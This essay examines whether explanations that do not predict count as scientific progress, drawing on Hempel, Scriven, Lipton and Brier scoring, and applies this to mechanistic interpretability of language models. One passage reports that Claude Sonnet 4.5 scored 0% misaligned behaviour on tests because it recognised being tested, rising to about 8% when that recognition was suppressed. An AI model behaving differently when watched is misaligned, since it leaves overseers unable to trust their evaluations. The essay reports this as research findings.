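# When understanding without prediction counts as scientific progress, and what this means for AI interpretability

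## The question and the background it needs

In much of science, researchers who can explain something can also predict it. An astronomer who can explain a solar eclipse can also give the date of the next one. In other fields, researchers can explain events that they can't predict. A geologist can say why an earthquake happened, but not when the next one will come. Similarly, researchers who study the insides of AI models can sometimes say what inside a model produced a particular answer, but not what the model will do next. Their field, mechanistic interpretability, explains the outputs of a trained neural network in terms of the network's internal parts and the causal relations between them.

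Philosophers of science have argued for decades about whether explanations that predict little count as progress. The question has practical importance for AI because developers and governments have to decide what to do with models that nobody fully understands, and they need to know how far they can rely on an explanation.

### What a trained network is

A neural network takes in numbers, multiplies and adds them in many successive layers, and outputs new numbers. The multipliers are called weights, and a large model has billions of them. A language model, the kind of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. To produce a whole answer, a program repeatedly picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

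The weights stay the same from one text to the next. What changes is the model's internal activity: the intermediate numbers that the layers compute on the way from a particular input to a particular output. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, this activity takes the form of a running total. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer's work as

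$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the total after layer $\ell$. The attention term brings in information from other positions in the text, and the MLP term transforms the result, $h'_\ell$, at each position. Because each layer adds to the total, a researcher can ask how much each part contributed.

Gradient descent, an automatic procedure, adjusts the network's weights a little at a time so that, over a huge body of text, the network gives more probability to the tokens that actually came next. Engineers choose the data, the architecture and the procedure, but not the weights or what the network learns. Anthropic's researchers write in the post *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* that a model's strategies "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

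This ignorance is odd because a researcher can read every weight exactly, repeat every experiment perfectly and alter any part of the network at will, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They compare this to a biologist who knows the precise reactions in every cell of the body. That biologist might still be unable to say why a patient has a fever. Similarly, a person who reads a complete list of the weights has no idea how the network gets from Dallas to Texas.

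A behavioural forecast is a prediction of what a model will output or do on inputs not yet tried. Running the model shows what it does with a particular input, but only if somebody has thought of that input. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, note that the space of possible inputs is often far too large to test exhaustively, so unpredictable failures on new inputs are hard to rule out. Forecasts therefore need a basis other than running the model on the inputs in question.

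Single neurons, the network's smallest computing units, are also hard to interpret, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many neurons. Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis, and that neurons can respond to unrelated things for other reasons.

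### Finding Dallas inside a model

A feature is a pattern in a network's internal activity that researchers take to represent some property of the input, such as a mention of the city of Dallas. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) that the literature uses "feature" both for the pattern and for the property it represents. The pattern is what matters for experiments, because researchers can alter it.

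One way to look for a property is to train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input. To build one for Dallas, a researcher would record this activity on texts that do and do not mention the city, and train the classifier to tell the two apart. If it succeeds, the activity contains the information, but this does not show that the model uses it.

A probe needs a researcher who already knows what to look for. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second network that learns to rewrite the model's activity as a sum of a few features out of a large dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time one of Anthropic's commercial models. If $x$ is the activity at one token, the autoencoder approximates it as

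$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is the direction that belongs to feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$, which is never negative, is how strongly that feature is active. Training minimises the average of

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|d_i\|$$

so the autoencoder pays both for a poor approximation and for using many features at once. The largest dictionary held about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 of them were active on a given token. Among them were features for cities, for famous people and for the Golden Gate Bridge.

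Somebody still has to name the features, usually by reading the texts that activate each one, and the names are guesses. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a feature labeled "Dallas (city)" that responds to "Dallas", but also to local names such as the *Dallas Morning News* and, more weakly, to Texas and its counties. It could be a feature for the city or for that part of Texas. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) raises the same doubt about a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, which might be a feature for bridges in general or for famous landmarks.

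Steering offers a causal check. A researcher adds a feature's direction to the model's activity, or subtracts it, and watches the output. When Templeton and colleagues set the bridge feature to ten times its maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet generated text claiming to be the Golden Gate Bridge. But steering can miss its target and degrade the text. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) includes samples from a model steered towards London. At the best strength, one sample is about fashion in New York. At a higher strength, the grammar breaks down and the text describes a London exhibition celebrating the fashion of "the French capital".

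A circuit is a set of internal parts and the connections through which they jointly produce some behaviour. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered Austin. It might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might have worked in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. To find out, the team built a stand-in for the model from 30 million features that are easier to interpret, and followed how the features influenced one another. In the stand-in, Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with "capital" features to promote the answer Austin. Some shortcut reasoning ran alongside these steps.

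They then tested this account on the real model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that lead it to name a capital, it gave completions that were not capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features found with a matching prompt about Oakland, it answered Sacramento.

These were interventional predictions, meaning claims about what would change if someone altered a specified part of a system, and they came true. They are very different from behavioural forecasts. Nobody could use this circuit to predict how Claude 3.5 Haiku will answer a different sort of question. Lindsey and colleagues also report satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

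### What the explanations are for

An alignment decision is a choice about training, releasing, restricting or investigating an AI model, where the right choice depends on whether the model will act as intended. For example, a developer has to decide whether to release a finished model. If testers catch the model deceiving users, the developer has to decide whether and how to retrain it. If the tests find no problems, someone has to decide whether to trust the results or investigate further.

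According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for that recognition from the model's internal activity, the rate rose to roughly 8%. This gave Anthropic a reason to distrust the 0%, although it didn't predict what the model would do after release.

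No such decision depends on a Dallas feature. Researchers hope that methods that work for Dallas will also work for deception, and Templeton and colleagues found features related to lying and power-seeking. They cautioned against reading too much into this, since a model can represent the concept of lying, or be able to lie, without actually lying to anyone.

### What the two sides ask for

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets three requirements for claims about a model's internals. A claim must be falsifiable, meaning a targeted test or intervention could in principle prove it wrong. It must be reproducible, meaning the method finds the same mechanism from run to run and the finding holds under small disturbances and a change of data. It must also be predictive, giving testable expectations about conditions nobody has examined yet, including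 where the model is likely to fail.

Lee and colleagues use an example from translation to argue for requiring prediction. The English phrase "the doctor" leaves the doctor's sex open, while Spanish has to mark it. Suppose a model picks the masculine form and researchers find a neuron responsible, but in the training data every doctor was a man and every man a doctor. The neuron might represent "doctor", in which case the model is inferring sex from profession and may need correcting. Or it might represent "male", in which case its role is no sign of bias. Both readings are reproducible on data of the same kind, and only an unfamiliar case, such as a woman doctor, can separate them. They therefore call falsifiability and reproducibility "necessary but not sufficient" for action. The Dallas feature raises the same sort of problem, and testing it on a text about a neighbouring city that never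 mentions Dallas would help to settle it.

Lee and colleagues grade four families of interpretability methods, and none meets all three requirements. Probes pass on reproducibility and get a "maybe" on the other two. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility, in part because the features they find depend on the texts they are trained on. In one case, a feature for refusing requests that researchers had found in chat transcripts did not carry over to ordinary web text. The grades are judgements made without a scoring procedure, but the refusal case is a concrete failure.

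Other researchers put deep understanding first and expect the uses to follow. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao wants to understand networks fully. Gao argues that we can't know when a safety method will stop working unless we know why it works, and that this knowledge is more likely to carry over to future models that look very different. Gao concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest available measures. The forum post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* describes such research as a slow bet whose payoff nobody can specify in advance, and Richard Ngo has made a similar point about Newton and Darwin.

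Some past cases support this view. Christopher Potts's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists practical gains from interpretability, including better designs for a rival type of language model that followed from the discovery of one kind of circuit. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 account of how certain layers store information, which recommended no specific action but helped prompt later work on editing what a model knows. These examples are all successes, with no count of the findings that led to nothing useful. Knowing whether a model is safe to release is also a different kind of benefit from better designs or editing tools.

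Kästner and Crook expect that understanding an AI system will also let us predict its behavior. Their example is CLIP, an image model that mistook an apple for a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Researchers found neurons inside CLIP that respond to both pictures and written words, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. This is encouraging, but it is only one case. Barez and colleagues say the wider assumption that mechanistic understanding makes AI systems safer is largely untested.

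### True, progress, or enough to act on

Part of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether an explanation is true, whether finding it is progress, and whether it is enough to act on.

For Ayonrinde and Jaburi, a true explanation must be faithful, meaning that its intermediate steps match the model's own. An explanation can give the same outputs as the model and still be wrong about how the model reaches them. Faithfulness is hard to establish even in the Dallas example, because the circuit describes the stand-in, which copies the real model imperfectly, and because the experiments' design guaranteed some of the confirming effects inside the network. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to the real model's final output, and its answer of Sacramento after California replaced Texas is good evidence by that standard. Williams and colleagues add that there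 may be no single correct way to divide a network into parts, since an experimenter's settings can make the features coarser or finer. Several descriptions could then be true, but each must get the effect of swapping Texas for California right.

Research can count as progress without establishing a general rule or making a practical proposal. Whether a model works out an answer in steps or recalls a memorised sentence is a real question about how these systems function, and one well-tested case is enough to show that a model can work in steps. Orgad and colleagues want researchers to judge interpretability by the decisions it makes possible, but they also call exploratory work imperative for the field, even when it makes no practical proposal.

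Lee and colleagues count an insight as leading to action only if people outside interpretability research make a decision they would not have made without it. The Dallas circuit has led to no such decision, but that has no bearing on whether it is true. A wrong interpretation can also be useful, since a feature with the wrong label may still steer a model in the desired direction. Barez and colleagues regard a successful intervention as much weaker evidence than a precisely identified mechanism. So Lee and colleagues could be right about what a decision needs, and Gao could also be right about what research should aim for.

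How much is enough also depends on the decision. A developer can sensibly open an investigation because a deception feature was active, even if the feature's label is doubtful. Releasing a model because no such feature was active is riskier, since it assumes that the dictionary contains every feature that matters. Templeton and colleagues say that their dictionary is incomplete, and their autoencoders may have left as much as 35% of the variance in the model's activity unexplained.

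## What counts as a prediction

Lee and colleagues want explanations of AI models to be predictive, meaning that they give expectations about conditions nobody has examined yet. A weather forecaster usually uses "prediction" to mean a statement about tomorrow. So people who complain that a science makes no predictions may have different failings in mind, some much more serious than others.

### Forecasts, fossils and eclipses

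A forecast is a statement made in advance that a particular event will happen or has a certain probability of happening. "There is a 70% chance of rain in Boston tomorrow" is a forecast.

A novel prediction is a claim about something the predictor does not yet know, derived from a hypothesis. It can be about the past. Heather Douglas argues in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* (2009) that prediction is relative to what the predictor knows, not to time. For example, palaeontologists can derive from evolutionary theory which kinds of fossils to expect in rocks of a certain age, and that they won't find human fossils alongside a *Tyrannosaurus*. These claims are predictions because fossils still in the ground could show them to be wrong. For Douglas, a claim about a fossil that somebody else had already dug up would also be a prediction, as long as the person making the claim didn't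 know about the find.

A retrodiction is an inference from present evidence to a past event. For example, an astronomer can work back from the current orbits of the Earth and the Moon to an eclipse over ancient Babylon. This can also lead to a novel prediction. If someone later finds a Babylonian astronomer's diary for that day, it should mention the eclipse.

Accommodation means building a hypothesis to fit evidence that is already known. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning substances gave off phlogiston. When they learned that some substances gain weight as they burn, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston had negative weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) uses this as an example of a hypothesis that fit the evidence but clashed with people's other beliefs about weight.

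Interventional predictions are about the effects of altering something. One example is the prediction that replacing Texas with California inside Claude 3.5 Haiku would change its answer to Sacramento. Forecasting does not require knowing such effects. A falling barometer is a good basis for forecasting rain, even though pushing the needle down would not make it rain.

Philosophers call evidence "use-novel" if scientists already knew it but didn't use it to build the theory it supports. For example, astronomers knew long before Einstein that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way that Newton's theory did not readily explain. General relativity gives the right shift, and on the usual account Einstein didn't use the shift to build the theory. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, counts use-novel evidence as predicted rather than accommodated, because nobody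 designed the theory to fit it. However, a theorist who knows about a result may tailor a theory to it without realising.

### Events, rates and averages

Predictions also differ in how much detail they give. If it rains on three days out of ten in some town, a resident can predict that about 30% of next year's days will be wet. This prediction of a rate may come true every year, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella on Tuesday, which requires a prediction about a single event.

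An average can leave out even more. An average of 3 millimetres of rain a day could mean steady drizzle, or nine dry days followed by 30 millimetres on the tenth. Similarly, a tester might know that an AI model gives a harmful answer to one request in 10,000 without knowing which requests cause it.

Predictions of rates and averages can still fail. If the town has 200 wet days next year, the resident was wrong.

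### Scoring a probability

A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain is not simply wrong if the day stays dry. The usual way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). In its most common form today, it is

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

where $N$ is the number of forecasts, $p_i$ is the probability the forecaster gave to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. This version scores only one outcome, such as rain. Brier originally added up the squared errors for every possible outcome, here rain and no rain, which doubles the score when there are two.

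| Forecast of rain | What happened | Rain only | Rain and no rain summed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | rain | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 70% | dry | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| 50% | either | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 100% | dry | 1 | 2 |

Both conventions are in current use. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives 0.25 as the score of an unskilled forecaster who always says 50%. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a test environment for AI forecasters, uses the sum, so the same forecaster would score 0.5. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) divides the sum by the number of outcomes, which gives 0.25 again. A score of 0.3 is therefore worse than always saying 50% if that baseline scores 0.25, but much better if it scores 0.5.

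The scores are also hard to interpret because they are squared probabilities. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds suggest subtracting the square root of the score from 1. Someone who always says 50% then gets 50%, and a perfect forecaster gets 100%.

Brier scored ten real forecasts from a period when it rained three times out of ten. They got 0.19 on the summed version of his score, where lower is better. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have got 0.42, and one who said 20% every time would have got 0.44. A forecaster therefore gains a little by getting the rate right and much more by telling the wet days from the dry ones.

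The Brier score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is $q$ but announces $p$, the score they should expect, counting rain only, is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

This is lowest when $p = q$. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. The *Scores FAQ* of the forecasting website Metaculus describes an improper rule, which gives forecasters points equal to the probability they put on what actually happened. Exaggerating can raise a forecaster's expected score under this rule. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance should expect 0.58 points for saying 70% and 0.70 for saying 100%.

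The last term in the equation, $q(1-q)$, is the score that remains when the forecaster gives exactly the right probability. It is very small for rare events, so an average Brier score can hide how good someone is at forecasting them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) illustrates this with 50 questions about events that happen half the time and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who is perfect on the rare events and has no skill on the others scores 0.125. A forecaster who has no skill on the rare events but is somewhat better than chance on the others scores about 0.1. Lower scores are better, so the second forecaster ranks higher, even though the first would be more useful to someone mainly worried about rare disasters.

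### Does it matter who knew what?

In *State of the field* (2013), Douglas and P.D. Magnus imagine three scientists. One predicts a result from her theory and then finds it. Another finds the result and adjusts his theory to fit. The third secretly finds the result, adjusts her theory to fit, and then announces the result as a prediction. All three end up with a theory that fits the evidence. Most people feel that the third scientist lied about how good her evidence was, though her lie would be trivial if fit were all that mattered.

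Philosophers have disagreed since the nineteenth century about whether prediction gives a theory special support. William Whewell thought that true theories should predict phenomena as well as account for them. John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that this reason, rather than the prediction, makes the hypothesis stronger.

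Robin Collins defended a similar view in 1994, arguing that the theory's structure and its relation to the evidence ultimately matter, not when anybody thought of it. Peter Lipton disagrees with this view but accepts a good argument for it, which is that a theory built to fit known data would still have been refuted if the data had been different. Lipton (1998), in *Cambridge Contributions*, describes a boy who shoots an arrow at a barn and then paints a target around it. Nobody would be impressed, and accommodated evidence can seem equally worthless if we confuse the theory with the theorist, who could have avoided embarrassment by building a different theory.

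Accommodated evidence can be excellent. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, give the example of Marsha, who measures her desk at 150 centimetres and concludes that it is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide. Her conclusion is justified even though she predicted nothing.

Lipton's own argument for prediction is that it guards against fudging. Scientists want theories that are simple and fit a wide range of evidence, but it is hard to have both. A scientist who already has awkward data may complicate the theory to fit it, perhaps without noticing. Before the result is known, the scientist can't tell which complication to add. Lipton compares this to a double-blind drug trial, where the doctor's judgement is more reliable because the doctor doesn't know which patients got the drug.

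A theory's history is useful evidence about whether it was fudged, because scientists are imperfect judges of theories, and a scientist who has just made a theory fit the data is especially likely to think it is coherent. If scientists were perfect judges, they could see the fudging in the theory itself, as they can with negative weight, and wouldn't need to ask about its history.

Hitchcock and Sober make the worry more precise. If a researcher has ten measurements, each with some error, a curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass through all ten points exactly. But the curve will have followed the errors as well as the real pattern, so it will probably do badly on the eleventh point. This is overfitting. One remedy is the Akaike criterion, which scores a family of curves by

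$$\log \Pr(\text{data} \mid \text{best-fitting curve}) - k$$

where $k$ is the number of adjustable numbers. Higher is better, so each extra adjustable number has to improve the fit enough to pay for itself.

Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists, Penny and Annie. Penny builds her theory on part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers on all of it. If we can calculate the Akaike score of both theories, it makes no difference who predicted what. If we don't know what the theories are or how they were made, Penny's success is a reason to think that she didn't overfit. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. Douglas and Magnus reply that the Akaike criterion rests on assumptions that can't be checked with the criterion, and that successful predictions help to show that a researcher is applying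 it properly. They also point out that most scientific theories are not curves, so no such formula exists for them.

The two sides agree on more than it seems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Collins agrees that learning that a theory predicted its evidence can tell us something about the theory's structure, but denies that prediction has any value beyond that. Roger White argued in 2003 that it does. He compares a theorist whose prediction succeeds to an archer who hits a target she didn't paint herself. The success is evidence that her way of choosing theories tends to lead to the truth, which it wouldn't be if she had designed her theory to fit. Even a scientist with all the available evidence can't be sure how reliable everyone's instruments and standards of judgement are, so successful predictions are still informative. White's argument seems right for real cases,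 since nobody who has to assess a hypothesis knows everything about it.

This doesn't mean that the date matters in itself. Patrick Maher imagined someone who correctly predicts 99 coin flips, and someone else who watches the flips and then recites the results. Most people would trust only the first person's guess about the hundredth flip. Marc Lange then changed the example so that the flips alternate between tails and heads. Now both people seem about equally trustworthy, because anyone can see the pattern. In Maher's version, the successful predictions were a sign of a pattern that nobody else could see.

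In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, John Worrall also denies that the order in time matters. He asks instead what the evidence was needed for. For example, the wave theory of light doesn't specify the wavelength of sodium light, but physicists can calculate it from the light and dark stripes that appear when sodium light passes through two slits. If they do, they can't also count the stripes as evidence that light is a wave. But if the same wavelength gives the right pattern for a single slit, the single-slit pattern is evidence for the wave theory.

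Dellsén argues that accommodation has an advantage too, because it gives some protection against fraud. Scientists who have staked their theory on a prediction have a motive to fake the data, and they don't have this motive if they built the theory to fit data they already had. Dellsén thinks this is compatible with prediction having advantages of its own.

### Twenty hypotheses

A hypothesis can also fit by luck, without any fudging, if researchers try enough of them. Suppose that a researcher tries 20 false hypotheses on the same data, and that each has a 5% chance of fitting by luck, independently of the others. The chance that at least one fits is

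$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

or about 64%. If the researcher publishes only the hypothesis that fits, readers will think that there was a 5% chance of such a result by luck.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a real study with this problem. The study compared many infant experiences, such as nursing and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting. Several correlations were high, but with so many comparisons, some were likely to be high by chance.

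One solution is to test the hypotheses again on new data. The chance that any of the 20 fits both sets of data by luck is $1 - (1 - 0.05^2)^{20}$, or about 5%. Another is to demand a much better fit to the original data, one that each false hypothesis has only a 0.25% chance of achieving. This also reduces the overall chance to about 5% without any novel prediction, which is a point in Collins's favour. But the stricter standard only works if everyone knows how many hypotheses the researcher tried. If the researcher picks one hypothesis and tests it on new data, it has a 5% chance of passing by luck no matter how many others were discarded.

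Chance matches can be much more common in interpretability. Templeton and colleagues found 34 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. If someone searched these for one that is active on a few deceptive texts, and each feature had a one-in-a-million chance of matching by luck, there would be about 34 false matches. A researcher who picks one of them and labels it "deception" has only accommodated those texts. To test the label, they need to try it on texts that weren't used to choose it.

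### When a hypothesis is really untested

The lucky hypothesis, unlike Marsha's conclusion about her desk, has not passed what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a severe test, which is one that a hypothesis would probably fail if it were false. If the desk were 180 centimetres wide, the tape would almost certainly have shown it.

By this standard, a hypothesis that gives no forecasts can still be well tested. Fossils can refute claims about extinct animals, and the hypothesis about the Dallas circuit could have failed when researchers swapped in California. A hypothesis that predicts only rates can also be tested, given enough cases, but passing gives no reason to trust it about a particular case.

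If a hypothesis was made to fit all the evidence for it, how strongly that evidence supports it depends on how much freedom its author had. Marsha had very little. The two-slit stripes are good evidence about the wavelength of sodium light for someone who already accepts the wave theory, but they don't test the theory itself. Someone who was free to add complications, or to discard 19 other hypotheses, could have found a fit whether or not the hypothesis was true.

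The complaint that a hypothesis makes no predictions is most serious when the hypothesis has no checkable consequences beyond the facts its author built it to fit. If the claim that phlogiston has negative weight implied only that some substances get heavier when they burn, then chemists had not tested it at all.

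## Must a good explanation be able to predict?

It is reasonable to expect a hypothesis to have some consequences that people can check, but requiring that an explanation could have predicted the event it explains is much more demanding. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) set this requirement in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, and most later work on explanation either builds on their paper or attacks it.

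### The covering-law model

If someone puts a mercury thermometer into hot water, the mercury drops for a moment before it rises. The heat reaches the glass first. The glass expands and leaves more room inside, so the mercury sinks. Then the mercury warms up and expands much more than the glass does.

This explanation contains two kinds of statement. Some describe the particular situation, such as that the thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury and that it is now in hot water. Others are general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. Together they imply that the mercury will drop and then rise. Hempel and Oppenheim thought that all explanations of this type have the same form:

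$$C_1, \dots, C_k,\; L_1, \dots, L_r \;\vdash\; E$$

Here the $C$s are the initial conditions, the $L$s are the laws, $E$ is a sentence describing the event, and $\vdash$ means that $E$ follows logically. Philosophers call this the covering-law model.

The model has four requirements. $E$ must follow from the premises. The premises must include at least one law that the argument can't do without. They must be testable by observation or experiment, and they must be true. Hempel and Oppenheim required truth, rather than just strong support from the available evidence, because under the weaker requirement phlogiston might once have been the correct explanation of burning and then stopped being correct when chemists learned more. They thought it more natural to say that such an explanation was never correct.

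Hempel's 1965 essay *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* shows why the law matters. If some soap bubbles grew and then shrank, it follows that they grew, but this doesn't explain why.

The model fits some famous explanations in physics very well. Galileo knew that a suction pump can't raise water more than about 34 feet, and his pupil Torricelli proposed that the weight of the surrounding air pushes the water up. Mercury is about 14 times as heavy as water, so the air should support a column of mercury 34/14 feet high, or about 2.4 feet. Torricelli tested this and was right. His explanation also implied that the column would be shorter at high altitude, where there is less air above it. Pascal's brother-in-law confirmed this a few years later by carrying a mercury barometer up a mountain.

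### The symmetry thesis

Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that explanation and prediction have the same logical structure and differ only in what people know at the time. According to this symmetry thesis, every adequate explanation could have predicted the event it explains, and every adequate prediction could explain the event once it has happened.

The claim that explanations could have predicted their events follows in three steps:

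1. The premises of an adequate explanation logically imply that the event happens.
2. Whether they imply this doesn't depend on the date, or on whether anybody knows about the event.
3. So anyone who had known the premises in time could have worked out that the event would happen.

The claim that predictions explain needs stronger assumptions. Suppose someone deduces from true laws and true initial conditions that an event will happen. Once it happens, the argument meets all four requirements. But it is an explanation only if those requirements are sufficient, and Hempel and Oppenheim introduced them only as necessary conditions. Even so, Wesley Salmon, in *The First Decade (1948-57)*, part of a history of the subject, reads their paper as asserting both claims.

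### Predictions that explain nothing

The best-known counterexample is the barometer. If it were a law that a storm follows whenever a working barometer falls sharply, anyone who saw one fall sharply could deduce that a storm was coming. But the barometer's fall wouldn't explain the storm, because atmospheric conditions cause both. Salmon also gives a real case in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*. Long before Newton, sailors could predict the tides from the position and phase of the moon but had no idea why the tides rose and fell.

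Hempel discussed a similar case from medicine. Koplik spots, small white spots inside the cheeks, are an early symptom of measles. A doctor who sees them can predict a fever, but the spots don't explain the fever. Hempel replied that there may be no strict law that measles follows the spots, since a small injection of measles virus into the cheek might produce them without the disease. The same reply works for the barometer if the law doesn't mention altitude, since a barometer also falls when someone carries it up a mountain.

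However, this reply doesn't work for every case. If the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre flagpole on flat ground casts a 10-metre shadow. Given the angle of the sun and the law that light travels in straight lines, we can deduce the length of the shadow from the height of the pole, or the height of the pole from the length of the shadow. Both arguments use the same law, so doubts about the law can't be why only the first is an explanation. The obvious difference is that the pole causes the shadow.

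In 1965 Hempel still considered it an open question whether every adequate prediction is a potential explanation. The flagpole example seems to show that the answer is no, at least if "prediction" covers any inference from the known to the unknown, as Salmon thinks it should. In his 1978 lecture *Why Ask, "Why?"?*, Salmon defended the common-sense idea that explaining something involves finding its causes.

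Some good explanations don't fit this idea either. Douglas borrows an example from Peter Lipton about air force pilots who seemed to fly worse after praise and better after criticism. Neither the praise nor the criticism need have had any effect, because an unusually good or bad flight is likely to be followed by a more ordinary one.

### The patient with paresis

The philosopher Michael Scriven attacked the other part of the symmetry thesis in 1959, arguing that some good explanations could not have been used to predict the events they explain. He argued this about evolutionary biology and about paresis, a late form of syphilis. Only people with untreated syphilis get paresis, but most people with untreated syphilis never do.

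To see how this works, suppose that 1,000 people have untreated syphilis, that 10% of them develop paresis, and that nobody else does. These numbers are only illustrative. Salmon gives the real proportion as about 25%, but any figure below 50% makes the same point. With the illustrative numbers,

$$P(\text{paresis} \mid \text{untreated syphilis}) = 0.1$$

$$P(\text{untreated syphilis} \mid \text{paresis}) = 1$$

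A doctor who has to predict "yes" or "no" for paresis in each of the 1,000 patients should always say "no", and will be right 900 times. A doctor who can give probabilities should say 10% for everyone, which gives a Brier score of 0.09, slightly better than the 0.10 for saying 0%. Neither doctor can tell in advance which 100 patients will get paresis. But when a patient does get it, the doctor can be certain that untreated syphilis was the cause, because nothing else causes it.

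One of Hempel's two replies was that untreated syphilis doesn't explain paresis by itself. He compared it to buying a ticket in the Irish sweepstakes, which is necessary for winning but doesn't explain why someone won, because nearly everyone who has a ticket loses.

Hempel's other reply was that the explanation may contain a hidden premise. For example, strong ultraviolet radiation gives some people skin cancer but not others. He suggested that when we blame the radiation for a particular cancer, we tacitly assume that the patient was especially sensitive to it. If we add this assumption, and a law that sensitive people get cancer after strong exposure, the cancer follows, so anyone who had known about the patient's sensitivity could have predicted it. In practice, the cancer may be the only sign that the patient was sensitive.

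Hempel called such explanations "self-evidencing", because the event they explain is an essential part of the evidence for one of their premises. He argued that this doesn't make them circular, since a person who asks why something happened already accepts that it happened. Similarly, astronomers explain the dark lines in a star's spectrum by the elements in its atmosphere. The lines may be their only evidence that the elements are there, but that evidence can be very strong if nothing else could produce the lines.

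Scriven and Hempel both seem partly right, because "Why did this patient get paresis?" can mean different things. Kitcher's *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989) discusses Bas van Fraassen's proposal that a why-question always involves a contrast. Untreated syphilis is a good answer if the question is why this patient, rather than a neighbour who never had syphilis, got paresis. It doesn't explain why this patient got it rather than one of the 900 others with untreated syphilis, which the doctor would need to know to make a better forecast.

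### Must someone know the missing law?

Hempel and Oppenheim knew that people often give explanations without mentioning any laws. One of their examples is the explanation that a car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed. They regarded this explanation as incomplete because nobody could have predicted the accident from this information alone.

Some omissions are harmless, as when someone says that butter melted because it was in a hot pan, and everybody can fill in the rest. Others are more serious. Hempel discusses a slip by Freud, who wrote "October 20th" on a page of notes in September. Freud had just heard that a patient would arrive on 20 October, and he explained the slip as a wish that the patient were already there. Even if we accept a law that slips express wishes, it follows only that Freud's slip would express this wish in some way, not that he would write that date. Hempel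 called this a partial explanation. He used the term "explanation sketch" for an account that only points towards the relevant laws and conditions, which later research may fill in.

Scriven objected that we often accept explanations without being able to state the laws behind them. If I knock a table with my knee and an open bottle of ink falls off, I know why there is a stain on the rug, even if I know nothing about the physics of liquids. In another example, a car's radiator bursts after a freezing night because there was no antifreeze in it. If somebody doubts this, we can mention the law that water expands when it freezes. For Scriven, the law justifies the explanation, which was already complete without it. Carol Cleland has also objected to the demand for covering laws, on behalf of historical sciences such as geology.

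Hempel replied that a skilled carpenter can judge the area of a circle without knowing the mathematics, but this doesn't show that the mathematics doesn't apply. He also said that claims about a single cause have to be tested on other cases. If a doctor says that a treatment cured a patient, we want to see similar patients improve too, since this one might have recovered anyway. This is a good argument that causal claims have general consequences. But a finding that patients usually do better with the treatment is not a law from which this patient's recovery follows, so the argument doesn't show that the doctor needs such a law.

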